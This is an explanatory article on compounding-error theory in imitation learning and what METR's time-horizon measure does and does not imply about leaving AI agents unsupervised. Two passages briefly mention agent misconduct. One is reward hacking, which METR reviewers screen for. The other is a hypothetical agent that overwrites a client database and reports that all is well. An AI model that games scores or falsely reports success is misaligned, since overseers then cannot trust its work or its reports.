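# Compounding-error theory and how long AI agents can work without oversight

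## What a time horizon measures, and what it does not

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that works through a job in a series of actions instead of giving a single answer. Agents now take on jobs that would take a skilled programmer days, and every action is another chance to make a mistake. Compounding-error theory is a branch of machine learning theory that studies this problem in systems that learn by copying. It grew out of imitation learning, in which a machine learns a task from recordings of someone who does it well. Its central result is that small mistakes can lead to more mistakes, so that a long run goes much worse than a few short ones would suggest.

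The best-known measure of how long a job an agent can manage is the time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in 2025 and has updated it since. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the latest update, gives 27 hours as the highest figure for public models. A 50% time horizon of 27 hours does not mean that a company can leave the agent alone for 27 hours, and most of the reasons lie in how METR gets the number.

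### How METR gets the number

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, which uses 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. One task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data files from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from examples alone. An eight-hour task is to write custom graphics-processor code that makes a trading simulator thirty times faster. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). The November update added much longer ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

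METR times paid professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, as they do the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. One very slow worker raises this kind of average less than the ordinary kind. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work, but relied on researchers' estimates for 21 tasks.

In the original study, each agent then attempted every task about eight times. The current procedure uses six runs, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A program scores each run, and METR converts the score to a pass or a fail. For graded tasks, the pass mark is human performance. Reviewers also check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where the agent gets the score without doing the task.

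That leaves a success rate for every task, and METR fits an S-shaped curve through them. Write *t* for the human time a task takes. The chance that the agent succeeds is then

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *h* and *β* are two numbers fitted separately for each agent. (This is logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, rearranged.) When *t* equals *h* the formula gives one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The other number, *β*, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate, as METR (2026) spelled out in a March note on its modelling assumptions:

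$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Whether this is the right curve is disputed, and even if it is, the resulting estimate is imprecise. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite had few very long tasks and that the human times for those were more often guesses. According to METR's analysis, 80% of such guesses fall within a factor of four of the true length. Before the November update, METR marked everything above 16 hours as unreliable, so a figure of 27 hours depends heavily on the newer tasks.

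Measuring tasks by how long they take humans also has problems. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting the failed ones raises horizons by 28–47%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

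### Twenty-seven hours of what?

At six on a Friday evening, a trading firm tells its agent to rewrite the code that calculates risk, a job that would take a skilled contractor 27 hours. The agent's supervisor plans to review the work every hour and a half but goes home and forgets. Five quantities describe what happens next. Apart from the 27 hours, the figures are invented for illustration.

| Quantity | What it is | Friday evening |
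|---|---|---|
| Human time for the task | Working time a skilled person would need | 27 hours |
| Agent's clock time | Time that passes while the agent works | 4.5 hours |
| Number of steps (*T*) | Decisions in the run: commands, edits, searches | 900 |
| Unattended run | Work the agent does between two human interventions | 4.5 hours |
| Check-in interval | Planned amount of agent work between two human reviews | 1.5 hours |

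METR's measure concerns only the top row. METR states in its FAQ that a time horizon is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions, often writing in one go what a programmer would build up by trial and error. The example assumes they are six times faster. The unattended run and the check-in interval describe what the people around the agent planned and did, not the agent's ability. Either can be longer than the other. For example, an agent that stops after ten minutes to ask a question has had a ten-minute unattended run, whatever check-in interval was planned.

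So the agent finishes at half past ten, with even odds that the new code is wrong. Had the firm read "27 hours" as permission to leave it running until nine on Saturday night, the agent would have had time for 162 hours of human-equivalent work, six times its horizon. The predicted chance of success on a task that long depends on the curve's slope. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% ones. If they differ by a factor of five, *β* is about 0.86, and the chance of completing a single 162-hour task is about 18%. If the work were six separate 27-hour jobs, each with an independent 50% chance of success, the chance of getting all six right would be one in 64.

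On real tasks, though, an agent's chance of success varies widely even when the tasks are similar in length. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. Its results varied from run to run only on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore largely reflects a mix of tasks the agent can do and tasks it cannot, and the supervisor assigning a task seldom knows in advance which kind it is.

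A firm that wants better than even odds of success has to give the agent much shorter tasks. With the same slope, the 27-hour agent has an 80% horizon of 5.4 hours of human work, which it would finish in under an hour. Its 95% horizon is 53 minutes of human work, which would take it nine minutes. The formula also gives a 99% horizon of eight minutes of human work, but that figure is unreliable. One of the original paper's main authors estimated, in a note METR published nine months after the paper, that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, which is more per band than the whole suite then held. The slope is also uncertain. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of only a little over an hour, a ratio of about ten. The same ratio would cut the 27-hour agent's 80% horizon from 5.4 hours to 2.7.

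A time horizon is based only on how often an agent succeeds, but a firm also cares about the damage done when it fails. A failed run scores zero whether the agent stopped and reported that it was stuck or overwrote the client database and reported that all was well. An agent that tidies a copy of old data can safely run all night even if it fails half the time, while one that can make payments might need supervision at a 99% success rate. How much harm a failure does, whether anyone would notice it and whether it can be undone all depend on where the agent is used, and test suites don't include that information.

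The 27 hours also depend on who does the work and what kind of work it is. METR's professionals are new to each task, like a new hire. When Kwa and colleagues compared groups of people on a small set of METR's own code fixes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If that ratio held here, the firm's own programmer could do the Friday job in about 1.5 to 5.5 hours. According to METR's note, horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a graphical program, were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, mostly because of poor perception. At that ratio, an agent with a 27-hour horizon for software would have a horizon of 16 to 40 minutes for visual computer use.

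### Copying an expert, and where copying goes wrong

None of this explains why success should fall as tasks get longer. One explanation comes from imitation learning, where the standard example is a car.

Suppose engineers record a careful human driver, the expert, and want a model that steers the same way. The model is a policy, a rule that picks the next action from the current situation. Here, it takes a camera picture and outputs a steering angle. The simplest way to get a policy is behaviour cloning, which trains it to predict an expert's actions from recorded runs, with no practice of its own.

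The careful driver keeps to the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain hardly any pictures taken close to the kerb. When the policy drives, it steers slightly too little in some bend, and the car ends up a hand's breadth to the right of where the human would have been. The view from there differs slightly from the recordings, so the next steering angle is a little more likely to be wrong. The car moves further right, where the recordings contain even fewer examples, and a few seconds later it hits the kerb, although no single error was large. The human would have corrected the first error without thinking, but rarely made such errors, so the recordings hardly show how to correct them.

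This is distribution shift, the difference between the situations seen in training and those the policy brings about when it acts. An ordinary accuracy test will miss it. If the engineers test the policy's predictions on recordings held back from training, they may find that it is right 99% of the time, but that figure only covers situations that arise while a human is driving.

Language models start out in much the same way. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large amount of mostly human text. The writer is the expert, the text so far is the situation, and the next token is the action. When the model writes by itself, it continues from its own earlier words instead of a human's. If those words contain a mistake, the model is in a situation where a careful writer would seldom have been, like a car near the kerb. Developers usually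 then train the model to imitate worked examples of an assistant doing its job well.

Reinforcement learning, the later stage, instead trains the model in situations created by its own behaviour, including its mistakes. The model attempts a task, often many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the actions in the better ones more likely. For the car, this would be practice in a simulator where it can wander towards the kerb and is rewarded for getting back. A finished agent is therefore only partly an imitator, and a theorem about pure imitators does not automatically apply to it. How much of the drift this practice removes is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on how closely the job resembles the practice.

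METR's tasks closely resemble the environments that models are trained on. METR points out in its note that anything a program can grade can serve as a training environment, and that developers train their models extensively on such environments. A horizon measured on automatically graded tasks may therefore overstate the agent's ability. The November update gives some support to this worry. Newsroom America reported that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, which takes judgement, its staff found none of the results useful.

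### Three claims

Arguments that use compounding errors to predict the future of autonomous agents often conflate three claims. The oldest is that errors accumulate faster than the number of steps, so a run twice as long can have more than twice the total error. This is a mathematical bound on total error, with run length measured in steps, and it holds under stated assumptions about how the policy learned.

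One claim is that an agent's success rate falls along a predictable curve as tasks get longer. Each run counts once, as a pass or a fail, however many errors it contained. Task length is measured by how long the work takes a human, and the curve describes one agent at one date.

The last is that we can forecast how this curve will move over the years. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but that trend is measured in calendar time, across successive models that differ in size, training and tools.

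Any of these can hold while the others fail. A car that scrapes the kerb fifty times and still arrives has made many errors but completed its task. A curve that fits this year's agent exactly gives no information about next year's. The firm with the Friday job needs an answer in hours of agent work between reviews. To get that from any of the three, it has to convert steps or human hours into agent time and then estimate what a failure would cost.

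## Why a copied policy's errors can grow with the square of the task length

The bound on total error, the oldest of these claims, concerns a failure that is easy to reproduce. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a simple statistical model trained to copy a person's steering in a racing video game. The model predicts the steering well, even on recordings held back from training, but when it steers the car itself, it fails three or four times a lap. Adding more recordings does not fix this.

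The bound is a limit on how badly a copy can do when it acts on its own, given how accurate it is on recordings.

### The bound and its premises

Suppose a copy picks the wrong action in 1% of the situations its expert gets into. If mistakes had no after-effects, a run of 100 steps would contain about one. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the damage can instead grow with the square of the number of steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

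$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + \varepsilon T^2$$

Here *π\** is the expert's policy and *π̂* is the copy. *T* is the number of steps in a run, and *J* is the total cost of those steps, averaged over many runs. The error rate *ε* (epsilon) is the probability that the copy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations that arise while the expert is in control.

The analysis gives each step a penalty between 0 and 1. If deleting the client database is the worst thing an agent can do in one step, its penalty is 1, and an untidy line of code might get 0.0001. The bound holds however penalties are assigned within this range, so it has to cover the case where every mistake the copy makes is as serious as deleting the database.

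Because the error rate *ε* is measured only in situations the expert encounters, a copy with an *ε* of 1% might be wrong every time once it leaves the expert's path.

Finally, a copied policy is not guaranteed to recover from a mistake. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of braking. A driver who is braking at one moment is nearly always still braking at the next, so a copy can predict the recordings very well by repeating its last action, but a copy that does this will keep braking once it brakes by mistake.

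The original result applied to an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. This poorly describes someone writing a sentence or a program, because several continuations may be equally good. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues proved the same bound for experts whose actions vary in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020). In their version, *ε* is the share of probability that would have to move from some actions to others for the copy's choices to match the expert's.

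### Where the square comes from

The argument turns on the copy's first error. Until then the copy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in the expert's situations and its error rate is still *ε*. If that rate is the same at every step, the first error comes at step *i* with probability *ε*(1 − *ε*)<sup>*i*−1</sup>: the copy gets *i* − 1 steps right and the next one wrong. In the worst case it is lost from then on and pays the full cost of 1 for that step and every later one, which makes *T* − *i* + 1 steps. Multiplying each probability by its loss and adding up gives the expected loss:

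$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{i-1}(T-i+1) = T - \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^T\right)}{\varepsilon}$$

When errors are rare, this is close to *εT*²/2. A run twice as long is about twice as likely to contain an error, and the first error spoils twice as many steps on average, so the total is about four times as large.

The bound is *εT*² rather than half that because *ε* is an average over the run, and the errors may all fall at the start. Suppose a copy errs 10% of the time on the first step of a ten-step run and never on the others. Its average error rate is 1%, but if a first-step error causes the copy to lose all ten steps, its expected loss is 10% of ten steps, or one step, which equals *εT*². In general, the chance that the copy has already made an error at any step is at most *εT*. An error can add at most 1 to the loss at each step, so over *T* steps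 the expected added loss is at most *εT*².

The table shows what happens when the error rate is 1% at every step.

| Steps (*T*) | Expected loss if errors stay isolated | Expected loss if the first error ruins the rest | Ceiling (*εT*², or *T* if smaller) | Chance of an error-free run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 1 | 90% |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4 | 82% |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 901 | 1,000 | 0.004% |

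Doubling the task from 10 steps to 20 multiplies the worst-case loss by 3.7, close to the factor of four that a square would give, but doubling it from 1,000 to 2,000 multiplies the loss by only 2.1. The growth is quadratic only while *εT* is small, because a run cannot lose more steps than it has. When *εT* is large, almost every run goes wrong early, so the loss grows roughly in proportion to the run's length.

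The ceiling stops being informative even sooner. At a 1% error rate and 100 steps, it equals the length of the run, so it holds for any policy, including one that acts at random. For the trading firm's 900-step job, guaranteeing an expected loss of no more than 9 steps would take an error rate of one in 90,000, compared with one in 100 if errors stayed isolated.

Bagnell recommends reading *T* as the time over which one mistake can keep doing damage, which may be shorter than the full run. Suppose something, such as a set of tests that catches every fault, puts the firm's job back on track every 30 steps. The job then behaves like 30 short runs, and the ceiling falls from 810,000 times *ε* to 27,000 times *ε*. With one error in 10,000 steps, the ceiling falls from 81 lost steps to 2.7. For systems that run with no fixed end, Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and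 Environments*, proved a version in which later steps count for less. If each step counts 99% as much as the one before, the effective length is 100 steps, and the worst-case loss grows with the square of that length.

### Whether the worst case can happen

The true worst case is not much milder than this bound. Ross and colleagues point to a 2006 example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts a sequence one symbol at a time. An alternating row of 0s and 1s produces the same error formula as that example. Given the correct previous symbol, the program writes the opposite one 99% of the time. Left to itself, it works from its own previous symbol, so one slip makes every later symbol wrong until another slip puts it back in step. Over 100 symbols it gets about 29 wrong, although its error rate on the recordings was 1%.

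Ross and Bagnell gave an example in which a copy with error rate *ε* has a total cost of (1 − *εT*)*J*(*π\**) + *εT*². A copy would have this cost if it went wrong at the very start with probability *εT* and otherwise matched the expert. But the example only establishes that such a copy could exist. Rajaraman and colleagues pointed out that in this setting a learner would copy the expert perfectly after seeing a single recorded run.

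They therefore asked a harder question: are there tasks on which every possible learner suffers quadratic loss? They built one. In each situation the expert's action leads to a new situation drawn at random, and every other action leads to a dead end that earns nothing for the rest of the run. Some situations are so rare that the recordings will probably miss them. When the learner meets one of these it has to guess, and a wrong guess is final. With *S* possible situations and *N* recorded runs, the expected loss is at least about

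$$\frac{S\,T^2}{N}$$

up to a constant factor and never more than *T*. Behaviour cloning achieves this rate when the expert is consistent, so on such tasks no cleverer way of using the recordings can do fundamentally better. To keep the expected loss the same on runs twice as long, the engineers need four times as many recordings, each of them twice as long. Letting the learner practise and ask the expert questions does not help either, because a learner that has reached the dead end has nothing more to find out.

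Some mistakes are dead ends of this kind, such as sending a payment that cannot be recalled, but most can be corrected, as when a driver who drifts towards the kerb steers back. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, called the earlier example "pathological" for this reason and studied tasks where an expert who took over after one mistake would lose only a limited amount. For learners with only recordings, the worst case was still quadratic, because the recordings did not show how to recover. Practising with an expert on hand makes the growth linear on these tasks.

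Spencer and colleagues reduce the problem to a small example in which one situation carries no penalty and all the others carry a penalty of 1 per step. A single correct action leads from any bad situation back to the good one. The expert stays in the good situation, so the recordings never include that action. A copy that slips out once may therefore stay out for the rest of the run, even if a hundred steps remain, because it has never seen how to return.

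It is unclear how well these proofs apply to language models. They show what can happen on the worst possible task, and the two by Rajaraman and colleagues described here also treat every situation as unrelated to every other, so knowing what to do in one doesn't help in another. A language model that has seen thousands of programmers fix a failed command can probably work out how to fix one it has never seen. Still, people who train agents report the same weakness. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) treats distribution shift as a key limitation of training agents on recorded expert runs, and *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) describes how one early mistake can derail a whole run. Both papers offer these remarks as reasons for a new training method, not as measurements of how the loss grows with the number of steps.

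Even where the premises hold, the bound only sets a maximum on a copy's error, and *ε* and *T* alone are not enough to predict how far below it the actual error will fall. Spencer and colleagues trained copies on 25 recorded runs of each of several standard simulated control tasks. On one of them, balancing a pole on a cart, the copy matched the expert by getting the maximum score of 500 every time, which means it went 500 steps without a fall. Over that many steps, the bound allows total failure at an error rate of one in 500. The copy averaged 4,388 points to the expert's 4,515 on a simulated running robot, and 3,353 to 4,186 on a four-legged one, though scores on the four-legged robot varied widely from run to run. Spencer and colleagues concluded that these tasks are too easy to reveal compounding errors, which do appear in real driving.

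### Lost steps and failed runs

Everything so far has been about accumulated cost, while METR's benchmark records whether each run passed or failed. The two can come apart completely.

The trading firm's agent has even odds of completing its 900-step task. For simplicity, we can assume that a run passes only if it contains no errors and that the chance of a first error, *ε*, is the same at every step. The chance of an error-free run of *T* steps is then (1 − *ε*)<sup>*T*</sup>, so a 50% pass rate over 900 steps means an error rate of about 0.077%, or one error in 1,300 steps. Two agents could share this rate even if one makes isolated errors that each spoil a single step and the other never recovers from its first error.

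| | Isolated errors | First error ruins the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 50% | 50% |
| Average loss per run | 0.7 steps | 251 steps |
| Average loss per failed run | 1.4 steps | 502 steps |

Both agents get the same benchmark score, but the firm's reviewer has to correct only a line or two after one agent's failed run and discard more than half of the evening's work after the other's.

The formula (1 − *ε*)<sup>*T*</sup> depends only on how often the first error happens, not on whether that error leads to one lost step or a hundred. A pass rate that falls as tasks get longer is therefore no evidence of compounding in Ross and Bagnell's sense, because it would fall in the same way for an agent whose mistakes had no effect on one another. A high pass rate on long tasks is not evidence against compounding either, since an agent may rarely make a first error but fail to recover whenever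 it does.

Putting pass and fail into the theory itself leads to the same conclusion. Charge 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. The total cost of a run can then never exceed 1, and the first-error argument gives

$$P(\text{copy fails}) \le P(\text{expert fails}) + \varepsilon T$$

The square has gone. An early error can ruin more steps than a late one, but it cannot make a run fail twice.

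Real graders are more lenient than the one in the example. Most check only the finished work, so a run can pass even if the agent made a mistake and then repaired it, and the ability to recover raises pass rates. But an agent that takes a wrong turn at step 10 gets the same score whether it corrects the mistake at step 11 or step 800, so the pass rate doesn't measure how much work was wasted.

Testing for quadratic growth requires runs of several lengths, with a record of whether the work was in a sound state at each step. The runs must be short enough that most contain no error, because in longer ones the number of unsound steps is already close to its maximum. If doubling the run length roughly quadruples the average number of unsound steps, the errors are compounding. If it only doubles that number, each error does about the same amount of damage regardless of run length.

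## When errors grow more slowly, and when they grow faster

The quadratic bound applies to a copy that never practised, whose training controlled only its average error per step, and that did not know what its actions would lead to. Relaxing any of these conditions can slow the growth of errors. The bound also requires that the copy can match the expert's action exactly, and errors grow much faster when it can't.

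### Practising with the expert on hand

Ross and Bagnell's group proposed the standard remedy in the same 2011 paper that states the bound. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works like this:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first copy on the recordings.
2. Let the copy do the task itself, mistakes included.
3. For every situation the copy got into, ask the expert what to do there.
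4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new copy on everything.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times, then keep the copy that does best in validation.

In the early rounds the expert can take some of the steps, because a poor copy spends much of its time in situations that a better copy would never reach. For the car, step 3 adds pictures taken near the kerb, which the recordings lacked, and pairs each with the steering angle that leads back to the lane.

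Ross and colleagues proved that a policy's total cost then satisfies

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

Here *ε* is the copy's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to, whereas the quadratic bound used its error rate in the situations the expert's actions lead to. The new quantity, *u*, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. DAgger comes within a small constant of this bound after a number of rounds roughly proportional to *uT*. But it can't make *ε* small if no policy of the kind the engineers are training can handle both the lane and the kerb.

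The proof replaces the copy with the expert one step at a time, starting from the last step. Each replacement matters only if the copy would have erred at that step, which happens with probability *ε* on average, and then it changes the expected cost by at most *u*. There are *T* replacements, so the total change is at most *uTε*.

Suppose an agent makes one error per 1,000 steps in a 900-step job, editing a draft that has a version history. If it cuts a paragraph it should have kept, an expert who took over might need three steps to notice, find the old version and restore it. If no error is worse than that, *u* is 3 and the bound is 2.7 lost steps. Now suppose the agent can delete the only copy of the draft. If it does so at step 10, the expert can't recover it and the remaining steps are worthless. *u* is then close to 900 and the bound is about 810 steps, the same as the quadratic bound.

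Because *u* is a maximum, a single irreversible command in an otherwise forgiving job is enough to make the bound grow with the square of the job's length again. An average is often more informative, and the handover argument also gives the expected loss exactly. It is the chance of an error at each step times the number of steps that error loses, added up over the job. If one error in 100 destroys the draft, the rest lose three steps each, and errors fall evenly over the job, the expected loss is about 6.7 steps, of which the rare irreversible errors account for 4.

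Several groups have adapted the idea to language-model agents. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* lets the student model begin a run and a stronger model finish it. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* stays closer to the original. At each turn, either the student or its teacher is chosen at random to act, and the teacher is chosen less often as training goes on. The teacher also supplies its own choice of action for every turn. The students were small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and were tested on 466 real software faults from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

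| Training | Solved, 4B student | Solved, 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Behaviour cloning on the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

In on-policy distillation the student works alone, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's at every token it wrote. DAgger's 3.9-point lead at the smaller size amounts to only 18 tasks and could be luck, but the methods rank in the same order at both sizes. The reinforcement learning result is harder to interpret, because that student trained on only 293 tasks, while the others trained on 2,338.

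The same experiment measured distribution shift directly, as the gap between the 4B student's token probabilities and the teacher's during the student's own runs. With behaviour cloning, the gap fell from 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training on the teacher's runs continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. These averages over whole runs confirm that the shift exists, but they don't measure how it grows with the number of steps.

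### Learning from whole runs

Practice with an expert is expensive, and in theory it may be unnecessary. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved that plain behaviour cloning can avoid any dependence on *T* if it measures error with the log loss. The less probability the copy gave to the expert's actual action, the higher this loss is. It is 0.7 if that probability was 50%, and 4.6 if it was 1%. Language models learn to predict text by minimising the same loss.

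Adding up the log losses over a run gives the (negative) logarithm of the probability of the whole run. A copy that minimises the total is therefore the one under which the recorded runs, taken whole, are most likely. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the expected loss is then at most

$$\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

with probability at least 1 − *δ*. *N* is the number of recorded runs, *R* is the most that a complete run can earn, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner is choosing among. With 1,000 candidate policies, a pass-or-fail task and *δ* of 5%, about 8,500 recordings are enough to bring the copy within one percentage point of the expert's pass rate. It doesn't matter whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand.

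The argument again depends on the copy's first error. Until then, the copy and the expert take the same actions, so the chance that a run contains a disagreement is the same whichever of them is in control. A run with a disagreement can lose at most *R*. The quadratic bound limits the chance of a disagreement by multiplying the error rate per step by *T*, whereas log loss on complete runs limits it directly. Longer recordings also contain more examples of the same policy, so the error rate per step can fall as runs get longer. "No dependence on *T*" refers to the number of recordings, and a recording of a long job still takes more work to make.

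The result needs several conditions:

- The total reward must stay within a fixed range, as it does when a run simply passes or fails. If every step can cost up to 1, the loss grows in proportion to *T*.
- One policy must serve all the steps. If the learner needs a separate policy for each step, that adds another factor of *T*, and with costs at every step the square returns. This is how the result fits with the quadratic lower bound of Rajaraman's group, which allows a different policy at each step.
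- The expert's own policy must be among the candidates.

The guarantee is weaker for experts whose actions vary. On pass-or-fail tasks it still doesn't depend on *T*, but the loss may fall only with the square root of the number of recordings, so halving the loss can take four times as many recordings instead of twice as many. When every step can add to the loss, keeping the total constant on runs twice as long can also take four times as many recordings, and Foster and colleagues proved that practice with the expert cannot avoid this in general. Twice as many recordings are enough if no single action can change the later outcome by more than a fixed amount.

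*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives quadratic growth in the total variation distance between student and teacher texts for language models that learn only from text their teacher wrote. But that distance, like the chance of a failed run, is at most the error per token times the length, a bound that is linear in length.

Taken literally, the new bound is not very useful for a real model. A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each can represent 2 to the power of 16 billion policies, and the formula's limit on the failure rate would fall below 100% only after about 90 billion recorded runs. Trained networks do far better than such counting suggests, so experiments provide better evidence. Foster and colleagues trained copies of a simulated walking robot and of a player of the video game Beamrider. With total reward held to the same scale, the loss did not grow with the length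 of the run. The loss did grow in a third test, where small language models had to close a sequence of open brackets in the right order. The experts for longer sequences were more complex networks, so the longer task also required learning a harder policy. A 27-hour software job probably also requires a harder policy than a one-hour job.

### Experts that cannot be matched, and experts that slip

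When the recordings come from people, the expert's policy is seldom among the candidates. A programmer may have made a change because of a conversation at lunch, and a model that sees only the code can't reliably reproduce that choice. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) tested copies of experts on tasks of 50 to 450 steps where the learner could see only part of the situation. Loss grew strongly with length for behaviour cloning, even after allowing for the longer runs, and more weakly for DAgger. In Foster and colleagues' robot tests, loss grew little with length for copies that could match their experts. Together, the two results suggest that the main source of compounding is the copy's inability to match its expert, more than a shortage of recordings.

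Rohatgi and Block (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied the same problem for text when no available model matches the source. They proved that next-token prediction can fall short of the best available model by a factor that grows with the length of the text. A more robust version of next-token prediction keeps the factor roughly proportional to length, but no next-token objective can do better. A learner with unlimited computing time could keep the factor constant.

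Errors grow even faster when the expert sometimes slips. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, asked how many recordings a learner needs to do as well as the expert would without the slips. If the expert slips with probability *η* at each step, the number can grow exponentially with the number of steps *T*, as (1 − *η*)<sup>−*T*</sup>. With a 1% slip rate, about 37% of 100-step recordings are free of slips, but only 0.012% of 900-step recordings are. In the worst case, a slip takes the run off course for good, and only the recordings without slips show how to do the late part of the job. The learner may then need nearly three times as many recordings for 100 steps as it would with an expert who never slips, and over 8,000 times as many for 900.

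A learner that practises can follow the clean path itself and ask the expert what to do at each step. The expert answers correctly 99% of the time, and its slips average out over many questions. Sriraman and colleagues proved that the number of practice runs such a learner needs grows no faster than the square of *T*. The number doesn't grow with *T* at all if the expert, apart from its slips, always acts the same way in a given situation, and the slips are neither too frequent nor too concentrated on particular actions.

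They also trained small models to find the remainder when the sum of 31 numbers is divided by 7, writing out the intermediate results. The noisy teacher had a 20% chance of making an error at each token, and after its first error it wrote random tokens. Behaviour cloning learned nothing from this teacher, and neither did standard on-policy distillation, even after more than a million queries. A variant in which the student always takes its own most probable action reached perfect accuracy. With a clean teacher, cloning learned fastest, as Foster and colleagues' theory would suggest. The noisy teacher is an extreme case because it never recovered from an error, whereas human recordings usually contain the correction as well as the mistake.

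On-policy training can also go wrong as texts get longer. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) considers a student with two teachers, an expert and one that rates all texts as equally likely. The usual on-policy objective can then favour an opening simply because it has many possible continuations. Suppose the expert opens with A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. After A it always continues in the same way, but after B it chooses at random between two tokens at every step. If the two teachers are weighted equally, the student's ideal policy opens with B 57% of the time when four steps follow the opening and 99.7% of the time when twenty do, although the expert's preference for A is the same in both cases.

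Practice runs also do not all have to be as long as the job. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proposes choosing each run's length at random, with most runs short and a few long, because corrections at different points in a run often change the model in overlapping ways.

### Knowing what an action will do

A driver who knows how the car responds to the wheel can work out how to get back into the lane without having seen anyone do it. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) studies learners that also know the effects of their actions: how likely each next situation is, for every situation and action. Their algorithm copies the expert wherever the recordings show what the expert did. Everywhere else, it picks actions that keep the mix of situations it passes through as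 close as possible to the expert's.

With *S* possible situations and *N* recordings, the expected loss is at most about

$$\frac{S\,T^{3/2}}{N}$$

and no algorithm can improve on the power of 3/2 in the worst case. Doubling the run multiplies this by 2.8 instead of 4. At 900 steps it is 30 times smaller than the quadratic rate, ignoring constant factors. The gain comes from planning: after a mistake the learner heads back, so one error no longer means that all the later steps are lost. If the learner also knows that the expert's policy is the best possible one, it can do better still. For tasks with three situations and a reward only at the end, Rajaraman and colleagues found an algorithm whose loss doesn't depend on *T*.

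These proofs cover experts who always act the same way in a given situation, in worlds with few enough situations to list them all. A language model has broad but unreliable knowledge of what a command will do, so the theorem can only suggest why such knowledge should help.

### When an action is a number

So far, the copy could match the expert exactly by choosing the same word. But when the action is a steering angle, a copy that chooses 3.1004 degrees where the expert chose 3.1 has technically made an error, and it will make one at practically every step. An error rate of about 100% makes the quadratic bound useless, and Foster and colleagues' result fails for the same reason.

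*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that small errors can grow exponentially even in a stable system, meaning one where the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially fast. The paper constructs tasks that are stable both when left alone and when the expert is in control. On these tasks, the error of any copy that responds smoothly to its situation, and adds at most the same random noise everywhere, can grow at least as fast as 1.05<sup>*T*</sup> over *T* steps until it reaches a ceiling, which is a factor of about 130 over 100 steps.

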